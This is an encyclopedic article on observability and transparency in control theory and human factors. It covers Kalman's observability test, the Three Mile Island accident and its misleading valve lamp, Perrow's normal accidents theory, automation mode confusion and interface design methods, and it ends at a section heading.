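# Transparency and observability in system safety engineering and human factors

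## Observability in control theory before 1979

In system safety engineering and human factors (the study of how people work with machines), observability and transparency concern whether the operators of a hazardous system can tell what state it is in. If the operators of a reactor, an aircraft or a chemical plant are mistaken about its state, actions that seem sensible to them can be wrong for its actual state. Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical processes, gave this principle an exact form in 1960. Safety engineers took a closer interest in it after 1979, when operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did not realise that a valve had stuck open.

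In control theory, a system is observable if someone can work out its state from its measured outputs and known inputs over a period of time. Transparency is how far an interface lets an operator see and understand what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. An engineer can use algebra to determine whether a given model is observable, but not how transparent a system is, because transparency also depends on people.

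### The control loop

A control loop has four parts. The process is whatever needs controlling, such as a heated vessel of chemicals. A sensor measures something about the process, such as its temperature. A controller receives the measurement and selects an action, and an actuator, such as a valve or a heater, carries it out. The sensor then measures the changed process, and the cycle repeats. The controller may be a thermostat, a program, a person at a desk or a whole organisation. Feedback is the information the controller receives about the state of the process.

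In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked what kind of information control requires, and how much. He defined the state of a system as the smallest set of numbers needed at one moment to predict its later behaviour, given its future inputs. The state of a moving car, for example, includes its velocity as well as its position. Outputs are the quantities that instruments measure directly, and there are usually fewer of them than there are state variables. In *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, Kalman (1968) stated that in general nobody can observe the state itself, only outputs, and that many different states may share the same outputs. For example, a thermometer may read 80 degrees whether a vessel is heating up or cooling down.

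### Kalman's definition and the rank test

Observability grew out of a flawed design method. In the 1950s engineers considered stabilising an unstable process by adding a compensator, a device that reshapes the control signal, to cancel the unstable terms in the mathematical description of the process. They knew that real hardware never cancels these terms exactly. Kalman showed that the method fails even when the cancellation is perfect, as Friedland recounts in the textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability*. The instability disappears from the equation that links input to output but remains in the system. Either the input cannot affect it or the output does not show it, and even the smallest disturbance makes it grow.

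Kalman's 1960 paper states the definition for a restricted case, with readings at regular intervals from a single instrument and no input. A quantity that depends linearly on the state is observable if a finite run of readings fixes its exact value. The whole system is completely observable if this holds for every such quantity. The form now standard in textbooks treats time as continuous:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

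y = Cx

Here x is the list of n state variables, u the inputs and y the readings. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the inputs affect it, and C which combinations of state variables the instruments measure. The system is observable if a person who knows the three matrices and the inputs can recover any starting state from a finite record of y.

A linear system with constant coefficients is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², and so on up to CA^(n−1) has rank n. The rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) gave the criterion in this matrix form.

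It works because the way a reading changes also gives information about the state. The inputs are known, so an engineer can subtract their effect, and they are left out here. The reading gives one set of equations for the unknown state, y = Cx. Its first derivative gives another, dy/dt = C(dx/dt) = CAx, its second derivative gives CA²x, and so on. All these equations have the same n unknowns, and n independent equations are enough to solve for them. Derivatives beyond order n−1 add no new information, because the Cayley–Hamilton theorem shows that every higher power of A is a combination of the lower ones.

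If the rank is less than n, there is a nonzero change to the starting state that every row of the stack maps to zero. Two starting states that differ by this change produce identical readings for ever, so further measurement or computation cannot distinguish them. Gilbert (1963) described such a system as having modes of behaviour that cannot be determined from the available measurements.

Kalman also gave a procedure for finding the state, which engineers now call an observer. It runs an exact copy of the system's dynamics alongside the system itself. At each step the observer predicts the next reading, compares it with the actual one, and uses the difference to correct its estimate. For an observable system, the fastest version reaches the exact state after at most n readings. The 1960 paper's central theorem is that a system can be regulated optimally from its output alone only if it is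 observable and also controllable, meaning that the inputs can bring it to rest from any state. Observability remains a requirement of control, and it is one of four such conditions in Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a work on system safety.

### Two tanks

A small example shows both the power of the test and its limits. Tank 1 drains into tank 2, and tank 2 drains away. Write x1 and x2 for the two levels, and let them obey

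dx1/dt = −x1

dx2/dt = x1 − 2(x2)

Suppose the only gauge is on tank 2. Then C is the row (0, 1) and CA is the row (1, −2). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. If the gauge reads 3 and is falling at 2 per unit of time, the second equation becomes −2 = x1 − 6, so an operator can work out that x1, the level in the tank without a gauge, is 4.

If the gauge is moved to tank 1, C becomes (1, 0) and CA becomes (−1, 0), which is the same row with its sign changed, so the rank is 1. Tank 1 drains in the same way whatever tank 2 contains, so its gauge gives no information about the starting level of tank 2. Friedland treats this arrangement, two subsystems in series with instruments only on the upstream one, as a common source of unobservable systems. Another of his cases is a mass whose velocity is measured but whose position is not. Adding up the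 velocity over time gives the distance travelled, but any error in the assumed starting position remains indefinitely.

The importance of an unobservable part depends on how it behaves when left alone. In the tank example, the error in a wrong guess about tank 2 shrinks on its own by a factor of about seven in each unit of time. Friedland calls a system detectable when its hidden part is stable in this way, and says that a designer can usually ignore that part. This does not apply to a hidden part that grows.

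### When the model is wrong

All of this depends on the equations being correct. If tank 2 leaks 1 unit of level per unit of time, the true equation becomes dx2/dt = x1 − 2(x2) − 1. When the gauge on tank 2 again reads 3 and falls at 2, x1 is now 5. An observer who trusts the old model still computes 4, even though the rank remains 2 and the arithmetic is correct.

A careful observer may catch this fault. The gauge should read about 1.34 one unit of time later if there is no leak, but it will read about 1.14 with the leak, and the difference would indicate that the model no longer fits. An engineer who anticipated leaks could add the size of a constant leak to the model as a third state variable. The enlarged system has rank 3, so the engineer could determine the leak's size from the same gauge.

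Other faults cannot be detected from the readings. If the leak is instead in the pipe between the tanks and loses a fifth of the flow, tank 2 receives the same flow with tank 1 at 5 as it would through a sound pipe with tank 1 at 4. The readings match the old model at every later moment, so the observer will underestimate the level in tank 1, and a longer record will not reveal the error.

The inputs raise the same problem. The u in the equations is the input that actually reaches the process, but a controller often has a record only of the command it sent. If an actuator fails to carry out that command, the "known" input is wrong, and so is the state calculated from it. A rank test therefore shows only whether the readings would determine the state if the model held. The model is least likely to hold during a fault, which is also when operators most need the result.

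Engineers raised a related concern as soon as Kalman presented the work. In the discussion printed with the 1960 paper, J. Bray of the United Kingdom remarked that for systems with 40 to 100 state variables, the hard part was finding the coefficients by experiment on the plant. I. Rozonoer of the Soviet Union objected that the new concepts were precise only for systems of a special type. Kalman granted that the results covered linear systems and that basically nothing was known about nonlinear ones at this level of generality. *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability* (Hermann and Krener, 1977) later addressed nonlinear systems. Most real plants are nonlinear to some degree, so the linear test usually applies to an approximation near one operating condition, and an accident can move a plant far from that condition.

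### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Even with a correct model, rank is a crude measure, most obviously because it ignores noise. To find x1, the observer needs the rate at which the gauge is falling, which in practice comes from comparing two readings. If each reading can be off by 0.05 and they are 0.1 units of time apart, the computed rate can be off by 1, and the level in tank 1 could be anywhere between about 3 and 5. That error is as large as the one the leak caused. Taking the readings further apart would reduce it but delay the answer.

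If silt instead reduces the pipe's flow to a hundredth of its former value, the rank is still 2, but recovering x1 means multiplying by 100, which also magnifies every error in the readings. The rank drops to 1 only when the pipe closes completely, well after the operator has lost any practical ability to determine the state of tank 1. Friedland criticizes the standard definitions for the same reason, since an arbitrarily small change in one parameter can reverse the answer. His example is an electrical bridge circuit that becomes unobservable only at exact balance, which no real bridge achieves.

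Kalman had ended the 1960 paper by asking whether observability could be a numeric quantity instead of an abstract property. Several proposals followed. Friedland reports that in 1963 Kalman and two colleagues suggested using the determinant of the test matrix. Friedland objected that the determinant changes with the units chosen for the state variables, and in 1975 he proposed the ratio of the matrix's smallest singular value to its largest. This ratio compares the state differences that show up most weakly in the readings with those that show up most strongly.

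Another measure, the observability Gramian, accounts for time explicitly. Glad (2014), in *Dynamic Systems 2014, Lecture 2*, presents it as giving the energy, or total of the squared readings, that a starting state produces in the output over a stated interval. For the two tanks with a gauge on tank 2, over a tenth of a unit of time, one unit of water in tank 2 produces about 300 times as much energy in the reading as one unit in tank 1. Over an unlimited record the factor is only 3. The rank test gives the same result for both records, but an operator with seconds to act has only the short one, in which the water in tank 1 barely shows.

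Delayed readings can also cause errors. A late reading describes a past state, so the observer has to run the model forward to estimate the present one. This works if the process is undisturbed, but it cannot account for a leak that began after the reading was taken.

### Inferable, displayed and understood

Kalman's theory provides a test for whether a state can be inferred, which depends on the process, the instruments and the model. The interface determines whether the state is displayed, and a person's understanding of it depends on the individual and on their workload and training at the time.

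A state can be inferable, displayed or understood without being the other two. With a gauge on tank 2 alone, the level of tank 1 can be inferred but is not displayed. A designer could add a computer that calculates the level and displays "4". After the leak, the display would still show 4, which would no longer be correct. An operator may also read a correct figure without understanding what it means for the next few minutes, or without knowing that it is calculated rather than measured. Control theorists call the controller's picture of the process a process model. In a person, it is a mental model, and it can be wrong even when every instrument is accurate.

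The gap is clear where engineers have tried to use the mathematics of observability to design interfaces. Vinod, Summers and Oishi, in *User-interface design for MIMO LTI human-automation systems through sensor placement*, treat a user interface as the matrix C of a linear system and look for the smallest set of displayed quantities that still lets the user do the task. To make the problem solvable, they assume that the user understands the outputs and their higher derivatives. For the two tanks, the user would have to read a falling needle, judge how fast it is falling, double the reading and subtract the rate of fall.

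## Three Mile Island and Perrow's theory of normal accidents, 1979 to 1984

On 28 March 1979, the operators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, misunderstood the state of their reactor for more than two hours. In a pressurised water reactor like this one, pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it liquid, then through steam generators, where its heat boils a separate supply of water to drive a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser holds water with a cushion of steam above it, which operators use to control the system's pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high. If the valve sticks open, operators can close a backup called the block valve.

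### The accident

Just after 4 a.m., with the plant at 97 percent power, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down, the reactor water heated up and expanded, and at 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi) the relief valve opened as it should. Eight seconds in, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Radioactive decay kept producing heat, at first about 6 percent of the earlier output, so the core still needed cooling. The relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, once the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi. It stuck open instead and stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

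| Time from the start | What was true | What the panel showed | What the operators inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve had stuck open | The valve's lamp was out | The valve had closed |
| 14 seconds | Two closed valves kept emergency water from the steam generators | The emergency pumps were running; two lights showed the closed valves, but a maintenance tag hid one | Water was reaching the steam generators |
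| 2 to 5 minutes | Coolant was escaping | Pressure was falling while the pressurizer level rose | The system was overfilling |
| From 5½ minutes | Water was boiling in the core | The pressurizer level stayed high | The core was under water |
| 10 to 20 minutes | Escaped coolant was flooding the sump of the reactor building | A high-water alarm sounded, and later the neutron count rose | The water came from some other source |
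| After 1 hour | The coolant pumps were moving steam mixed with water | Vibration alarms sounded | The pumps might break, so they had to stop |

Misreading the water level did the most harm. Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started two high pressure injection pumps, which poured about 1,000 gallons a minute into the system. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because pressure is hard to control without the steam cushion. When the water level rose, the operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), often called the Kemeny Commission after its chair, John Kemeny, found that leaving both pumps at full flow would have prevented core damage even with the valve stuck open.

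The pressurizer really was filling up, but the operators mistakenly treated its level as a measure of the water in the whole system. That works only while the rest of the system is full of liquid. The leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so water flowed towards it, and steam forming in the core pushed more water the same way. The level therefore rose while the reactor emptied, and no instrument measured the water in the core. As in the earlier example of the leaking pipe between two tanks, a rule that worked in normal operation failed once a fault had changed the system.

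Other readings did indicate that the valve was open. The drain pipe behind it reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a slow leak had kept the pipe hot for weeks, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, expected extra heat anyway because the valve had briefly opened. The pipe would have been hot whether or not the valve had closed, and nobody had told the crew what temperature was too high or how fast the pipe should cool.

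The crew also had a rival explanation, a leak in one steam generator, which kept filling after they had shut its control valves. When they isolated it, the pressure in the reactor building dipped slightly, which seemed to confirm this. They did not close the block valve until 6:22 a.m., possibly at the suggestion of a supervisor arriving for the next shift. By then more than a third of the coolant was gone. The Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods, though nearly all the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel stayed inside the plant.

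### A lamp wired to the command

The relief valve's lamp came on when the control system signaled the valve to open and went out when it signaled the valve to close. The lamp's label, "Light on - RC-RV2 open", described the valve's position, but the lamp went out after a close signal even if the valve had stuck open.

In the notation of control theory, the lamp displayed the input, u, but the operators needed a reading that depended on the state, x. Suppose that a valve of this kind sticks open once in fifty closings. Someone who knows that the close signal was sent should put the chance of an open valve at one in fifty, and seeing the lamp should not change that estimate, because the lamp only repeats the signal. The lamp did usefully show the operators that the automatic system had sent the signal, but it gave no further information about the valve's position. A switch moved by the valve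 itself, or a flow meter in the drain pipe, would have given different readings for an open valve and a closed one.

The lamp was added after an earlier incident. On 29 March 1978, during tests at the same unit, a power failure caused the relief valve to open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) record *Safety Injection Occurs at TMI-2*, the operators did not realise this because they had no indication of the valve's position. Power returned after four minutes and the valve closed. The record lists "relief valve position indication" in the control room as a corrective action, but the lamp that was installed showed only the command sent to the valve. In the NRC's event diagram for 1978, a failed pressure switch opened the valve, so a command lamp might well have lit up that day. But it could not show that a valve had failed to respond to a command, even though the Kemeny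 Commission found that relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with reactors from the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox.

### How far the control room caused the errors

The operators had to pick out the useful signals from among many others. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, even in normal operation. Over 100 went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The printer that logged alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Several instruments also went off scale.

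The Kemeny Commission found that the plant's architect-engineer, Burns and Roe, had recognised during design that too many alarms could be dangerous but had not resolved the problem, and had never systematically checked how well the control room would work in a serious accident. The Commission also named operator error as the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident, but attributed the errors to training, procedures, control room design and failures to learn from earlier incidents.

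The NRC's own inquiry commissioned a closer study, *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, in which Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the accident. They built a full-size mockup of the control room from 280 photographs and had the crew on duty that morning walk through what they had done. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. The displays on three important sub-panels failed to meet 91 percent of the applicable design criteria. The gauges for the drain tank, which the plant's own procedure listed as a main way to recognise a stuck relief valve, were outside the main operating area and had no chart to show a trend. The relief valve lamp broke a military design standard in two ways because it showed a control action instead of the valve's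 condition and indicated that all was well by staying dark.

The study concluded that the errors came from design, procedures and training rather than from deficiencies in the operators. Part of the evidence was that Zewe had the highest score of all the unit's operators in the latest requalification examination, which makes it hard to blame a weak crew. His score does not show how much each of the other causes contributed, and the study did not test whether a different panel would have led the same people to the right diagnosis. By the study's own account, training was a large part of the problem. Only 5 percent of training time was on simulators, and the procedure for a loss of coolant described falling pressure together with a falling pressurizer level. The operators faced falling pressure and a rising level, which matched no procedure they had.

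### What regulators required

The quickest remedy was a 1979 bulletin in which the NRC told plants to instruct their operators to check pressure and other readings, not pressurizer level alone, when judging how much water the reactor held. Control room reviews followed, including GPU Service Corporation's *A Review of the Three Mile Island Unit 1 Control Room* (1980), which examined the undamaged neighbouring unit from a human factors viewpoint and recommended improvements. According to the news site BTW Media, the requirements that came out of the investigations included more simulator training and safety-parameter displays, which gather a plant's most important readings in one place.

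The NRC also applied the lesson from the lamp in its licensing rules. Section 50.34(f) of Title 10 of the federal regulations calls for a control room that directly indicates whether relief and safety valves are open or closed, has a safety-parameter display, and reflects current human factors principles in its design. A May 2025 presidential order required the NRC to revise its regulations throughout, with final rules due in November 2026, so this wording may have changed.

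### Perrow's argument

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow disputed the assumption behind these remedies, that a better control room and better training would prevent the next accident. Perrow classed most accidents as component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence that the designers anticipated. System accidents are rarer, and involve several failures that interact in ways nobody anticipated. Perrow estimated that about 10 percent of the 3,000 event reports that US nuclear plants filed each year described accidents, and that 5 to 10 percent of those, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents.

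Perrow called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are not visible or not quickly understood. Such interactions are more likely where unrelated equipment sits close together, where one component serves several subsystems, and where operators must infer important quantities from indirect measurements, as those at Three Mile Island had to infer how much water was in the core. A tightly coupled system has little slack, and its steps must follow one another immediately and in a fixed order, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene.

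Perrow's argument starts from the premise that any part of a system can fail, including the procedures and the people. In a large plant, several failures will eventually coincide. Designers cannot examine every combination, because a thousand parts form about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. Some harmful combinations will therefore have no alarm, procedure or training to cover them. Operators who encounter one have to form a tentative explanation, and they tend to forget that it is tentative once its first predictions seem to come true. Later evidence against it then puzzles them, much as it did the crew at Three Mile Island. They could work out the problem with enough time, but tight coupling leaves them too little. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's properties, even if they rarely happen.

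Perrow placed systems on a chart with interactions along one side and coupling along the other.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms |

A dam can fail disastrously, but people can usually understand how. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Perrow assigned these positions by judgement, without a measurement scale. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties in petrochemical plants and supported the theory.

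Perrow distrusted added safety devices because each is one more part that can fail or interact with others. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a safety committee had insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet, which did not appear on the blueprints. One tore loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Perrow counted the lamp at Three Mile Island as another such device. He listed it as one of four failures that interacted, along with the stopped feedwater pumps, the closed emergency valves and the stuck relief valve.

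Better organisation was not an easy solution either, because Perrow doubted that an organisation could be both centralised and decentralised. Tight coupling requires central control, since responses must be fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. Complexity requires the people nearest the equipment to decide for themselves, since they are the ones able to make sense of a small, odd failure. Perrow concluded that where the potential for catastrophe is great enough, society should redesign the system to be more linear and loosely coupled, scale it back sharply, or abandon it. In 1984 he placed nuclear power and nuclear weapons among the systems to abandon.

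### What better displays could have changed

An indicator showing the valve's actual position would probably have ended this accident early. Malone and colleagues assume that an operator checked the lamp about three and a half minutes in, when the pressurizer level passed its normal upper limit, and ruled out the relief valve because the lamp was dark. If the lamp had been lit then, it would have led the crew to the block valve before the water in the core began to boil. When the crew later closed the block valve, the pressure in the reactor building dropped immediately and the pressure in the cooling system began to rise.

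Such an indicator covers only one way of losing coolant, however. A crack elsewhere at the top of the pressurizer could produce the same rising level with the relief valve properly shut. A display of the margin to boiling would have covered more cases. The plant already measured the pressure and temperature needed for this simple calculation, but no instrument displayed the result. For much of the first hour the coolant was at about 1,015 psi and 550°F, and water at that pressure boils at about 548°F, so the display would have shown that the margin was gone, wherever the leak was.

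It is less certain that the crew would have understood a margin of zero. The Kemeny Commission found that they had never been specifically trained in the dangers of boiling in the core, although the owners believed that boiling had occurred in an incident a year earlier. The crew also disregarded accurate signs, such as the flooded sump. Every new gauge would have added to the 1,900 displays and 750 alarm panels already in the room. Replacing the misleading lamp would have been more certain to help than adding instruments.

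None of this refutes Perrow, whose claim is about a class of accidents. Perrow could reply that after one lamp is corrected, the next accident will come from a combination of failures that nobody has thought of. But Three Mile Island is a doubtful example of such a combination, because a similar sequence had occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same maker. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection pumps. No serious harm followed, because the plant was at 9 percent power and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that at full power the core might well have been uncovered. An engineer at another utility and an NRC official also gave warnings, but none of the warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The emergency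 valves, another of Perrow's four failures, distracted the crew but had no significant effect on the outcome.

Three Mile Island therefore looks more like a foreseen interaction that the industry failed to pass on than one nobody could have foreseen. The Kemeny Commission called an accident like it "eventually inevitable" because of the deficiencies it had listed, which people could correct. Perrow went further in *Accidents, Normal*. He granted that the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but argued that one was eventually inevitable even if it had.

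### The dispute over inevitability

Researchers who studied organisations with good safety records, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control, drew the opposite lesson. Their high reliability theory, as Perrow summarises it, stresses training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, described organisations that followed rank and procedure in quiet periods but let whoever had the relevant knowledge make decisions in busy ones. If that is right, an organisation can alternate between central and local control, and Perrow's dilemma is less rigid than it seemed.

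Perrow's best support came from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who in 1993 used accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system to test normal accident theory and high reliability theory. By Perrow's account, Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate because training was often ineffective and organisations protected their own interests and sometimes drew the wrong lessons or none. These findings weaken the assumption that organisations learn from close calls, as Davis-Besse does. They are less conclusive about whether accidents are inevitable, since the same history contains no accidental nuclear explosion, which each side can count in its favour.

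Leveson, Dulac, Marais and Carroll (2009) criticised both theories in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argued that Perrow was too pessimistic because the engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, or backup components. Redundancy does add complexity, but engineers can also remove a hazard or simplify a design. They thought the high reliability researchers were too optimistic because the organisations in their studies ran relatively well-understood systems. They also argued that both sides confused safety with reliability, even though an accident can happen when every component works as specified. The lamp, for example, did what its wiring made it do. Their criticism of Perrow is only partly fair, because he did recommend redesign. He doubted whether owners would accept the loss of efficiency.

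The theory is also hard to test. Perrow did not count the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez disasters as system accidents, because in each case people had made large and avoidable mistakes. If an accident leaves the category whenever someone could have prevented it, almost no event can count against the claim that system accidents are unavoidable. The theory would then also explain few of the worst disasters since 1984. A more modest claim survives these objections, that complexity and tight coupling make a false picture of the plant more likely and leave less time to correct it. That is enough to justify making hazardous systems simpler and slower where the drawbacks are acceptable. Deciding whether to abandon one requires comparing it with whatever would replace it, and *Normal Accidents* leaves out the everyday harm from burning fossil fuels, because that harm is not an accident.

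## Displays that show what automation is doing, 1983 to 2026

The operators at Three Mile Island had to work out what the plant was doing. As computers took over more control of plants and aircraft, operators also had to work out what the computer was doing. In supervisory control, the automation runs the process through its own sensors and actuators, while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in if it fails. The operator therefore also needs to know the automation's mode, its current target and the conditions that will make it switch.

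### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who automate a process because they think operators are unreliable still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. These tasks are mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

Manual skills fade without use. An operator who takes over after months of watching may set the process oscillating, and may then be unable to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings. People who run a plant by hand also have a mental picture of its recent behaviour, which someone who must take over within seconds lacks. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process.

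Monitoring is no easier, since experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Automatic alarms can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. The computer may also process more variables, and faster, than a person can check, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But the designers may have installed it because they did not trust human judgement on those decisions.

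Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a leaking tank at a set level by opening the inlet valve. As the leak grows, the valve opens further and the level stays constant. The level drops only once the valve is fully open. An operator who watches only the level learns of the leak too late to correct it gently, whereas the valve's position would have revealed it earlier. Bainbridge advised that automation should monitor for unusual movements of this kind and should fail obviously. For processes that can fail within seconds, Bainbridge advised, much as Perrow did, that nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

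### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The same knob on the autopilot panel set the descent in two modes. "-3.3" meant a slope of 3.3 degrees in one mode, while "-33" in vertical speed mode meant 3,300 feet per minute, roughly three times as fast a descent. The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute. French investigators could not establish the reason with certainty, but one of their main explanations was that the crew had meant to set the angle and had not noticed that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. Airbus later changed the panel to show vertical speed in four digits.

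If that explanation is right, the mode was on display but the crew did not take it in. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high, and nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, cite emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that the designers deliberately made MCAS invisible. They point out that "transparency" has two opposite meanings. Engineers who design networks or remotely controlled robots call a system transparent when users can see through it and forget that it is there, and MCAS was transparent only in this sense. In human factors, the word means that users can see into the automation.

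### Observable and directable

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that automation must be observable and directable for people to work with it. Users must be able to see what it is doing and what it will do next relative to the state of the process, and to redirect it fluently when they see a need to intervene. They argued that many automated systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative machines. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, summarise the proposal as calling for displays that show changes in the automation's state as they happen, which helps operators anticipate its next state and recognise abnormal patterns.

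Kalman's definition of "observable" requires only that someone could work out the system's state, whereas Christoffersen and Woods were concerned with what a user can see in time to act on it. The A320's panel distinguished the two descent modes, so an engineer could have worked out the mode at every moment from a record of the panel, and the autopilot would count as observable in Kalman's sense. But the crew may still not have noticed the mode in time to act. Conversely, an autopilot may clearly display its next action while a broken sensor prevents both the autopilot and the pilot from determining the aircraft's true state.

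Directability is similarly a stronger requirement than Kalman's controllability, which requires only that suitable inputs exist. If a pilot can correct the automation only by switching it off, the pilot can regain control of the aircraft but must then take over all of the automation's work at once.

### Testing a display formally

If the automation has a finite number of modes, a designer can check exactly whether a display meets some of these requirements. In 2002 Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a method that compares two diagrams, one of how the system moves between modes and one of how the interface presents those moves. The analyst sorts the modes into the classes that the user must tell apart to do the task, such as safe and unsafe, then starts both diagrams together and follows every possible event through them. The display has an error state if the system enters one class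 while the interface indicates another, a blocking state if the system makes a move that the interface cannot show, and an augmented state if the interface indicates a move that the system cannot make.

Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing*, applied the check to an airliner's automatic landing system. A pilot may have to abandon a landing at any moment before touchdown and climb away. The researchers used the aircraft's dynamics to compute the conditions from which it could land safely and those from which it could also climb away safely. An aircraft in the landing mode called "flare" may be able to land safely but not climb away safely. A pilot who sees only the word "flare" cannot tell whether the aircraft can still climb away safely.

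A related question is how few labels a display can use. *Immediate Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Application to User-Interface Design*, by Oishi, Hwang and Tomlin, calls a system immediately observable if the current label, together with the last or next event, determines the current state. The paper's example has four states and two events, a and b. States 2 and 3 share the label A, and states 1 and 4 share the label B, so the user can't identify the state from the label alone.

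| Last event | States it can lead to | If the label is A | If the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 or 4 | State 2 | State 1 or 4 |
| b | 1 or 3 | State 3 | State 1 |

Three of the four combinations identify the state, but after event a, label B could mean state 1 or state 4. In general, two states need different labels if the same event can lead to either. Event a can lead to three states, so the display needs at least three labels. Giving state 4 its own label, C, is enough. States 2 and 3 can still share A, because no single event can lead to both. The system always starts in state 1 or state 4, so the new label also identifies the starting state.

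Even with two labels, an observer who kept a record could eventually work out the state from later events and labels. But an operator who has to act now cannot wait for the next event and needs to tell the state from the current display. The lamp at Three Mile Island did not make this possible, because it was dark whether the valve had shut or stuck open.

The test assumes that the user remembers the last event and knows which states each event can lead to. With three labels for four states, someone who looks away and returns to find the label A cannot tell state 2 from state 3. Oishi, Hwang and Tomlin separately required the label to change whenever the automation changes state through an event that the user cannot perceive. They thought that a separate label for each state would probably be best where the interface is wired directly to the system. Their minimal set of labels was for links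 on which communication has to be limited, and a computer at the other end could decode it before anything reached the user. In an example with five aircraft flying in formation, four labels replaced 12 for one of the pilots.

Like Kalman's rank test, these checks are only as reliable as the model, so they will miss a stuck valve that isn't in the diagram.

### Displaying the physical relations

Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente wanted displays to help operators handle faults that designers had not anticipated. Their method, ecological interface design, starts from the physical relations that govern a process, such as conservation of mass and energy, and arranges the readings so that an operator can see whether those relations hold. An unanticipated fault is still subject to these relations, so it often appears as readings that do not balance.

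In the earlier example of two tanks, suppose that 5 units of water per unit of time flow into tank 2 and 6 flow out through the drain. The level should fall at a rate of 1. If it is falling at 2, water is escaping somewhere else at a rate of 1. A conventional panel would show the inflow, outflow and level as three separate numbers, each of them plausible. An ecological display might draw the two flows as bars above and below the tank, joined by a line whose slope shows how fast the level should change. The operator could then compare the slope with the actual movement of the level, without doing arithmetic or suspecting a particular leak. The display needs a flow meter on the inlet, because an inflow calculated from a model of tank 1 would be wrong whenever the model was wrong.

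Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente tested the method in a study they began publishing in 1996. Six people operated DURESS II, a simulated plant with two heated reservoirs, almost every weekday for six months. Three used a display of the components and the target readings, and three used a display that added the mass and energy balances. In normal operation, both groups took about the same time on average to complete a task. But people with the simpler display were less consistent, and occasionally took about twice as long as usual even after more than five months of practice. The group with the balances also diagnosed faults better. The experiment was unusually long, so the difference is unlikely to have come only from unfamiliarity with the displays. But with three people in each group, individual ability could explain some of it. As late as 2008, the nuclear industry had not widely adopted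 ecological displays, partly because few studies had used realistic plants and professional operators.

### Experiments with nuclear operators

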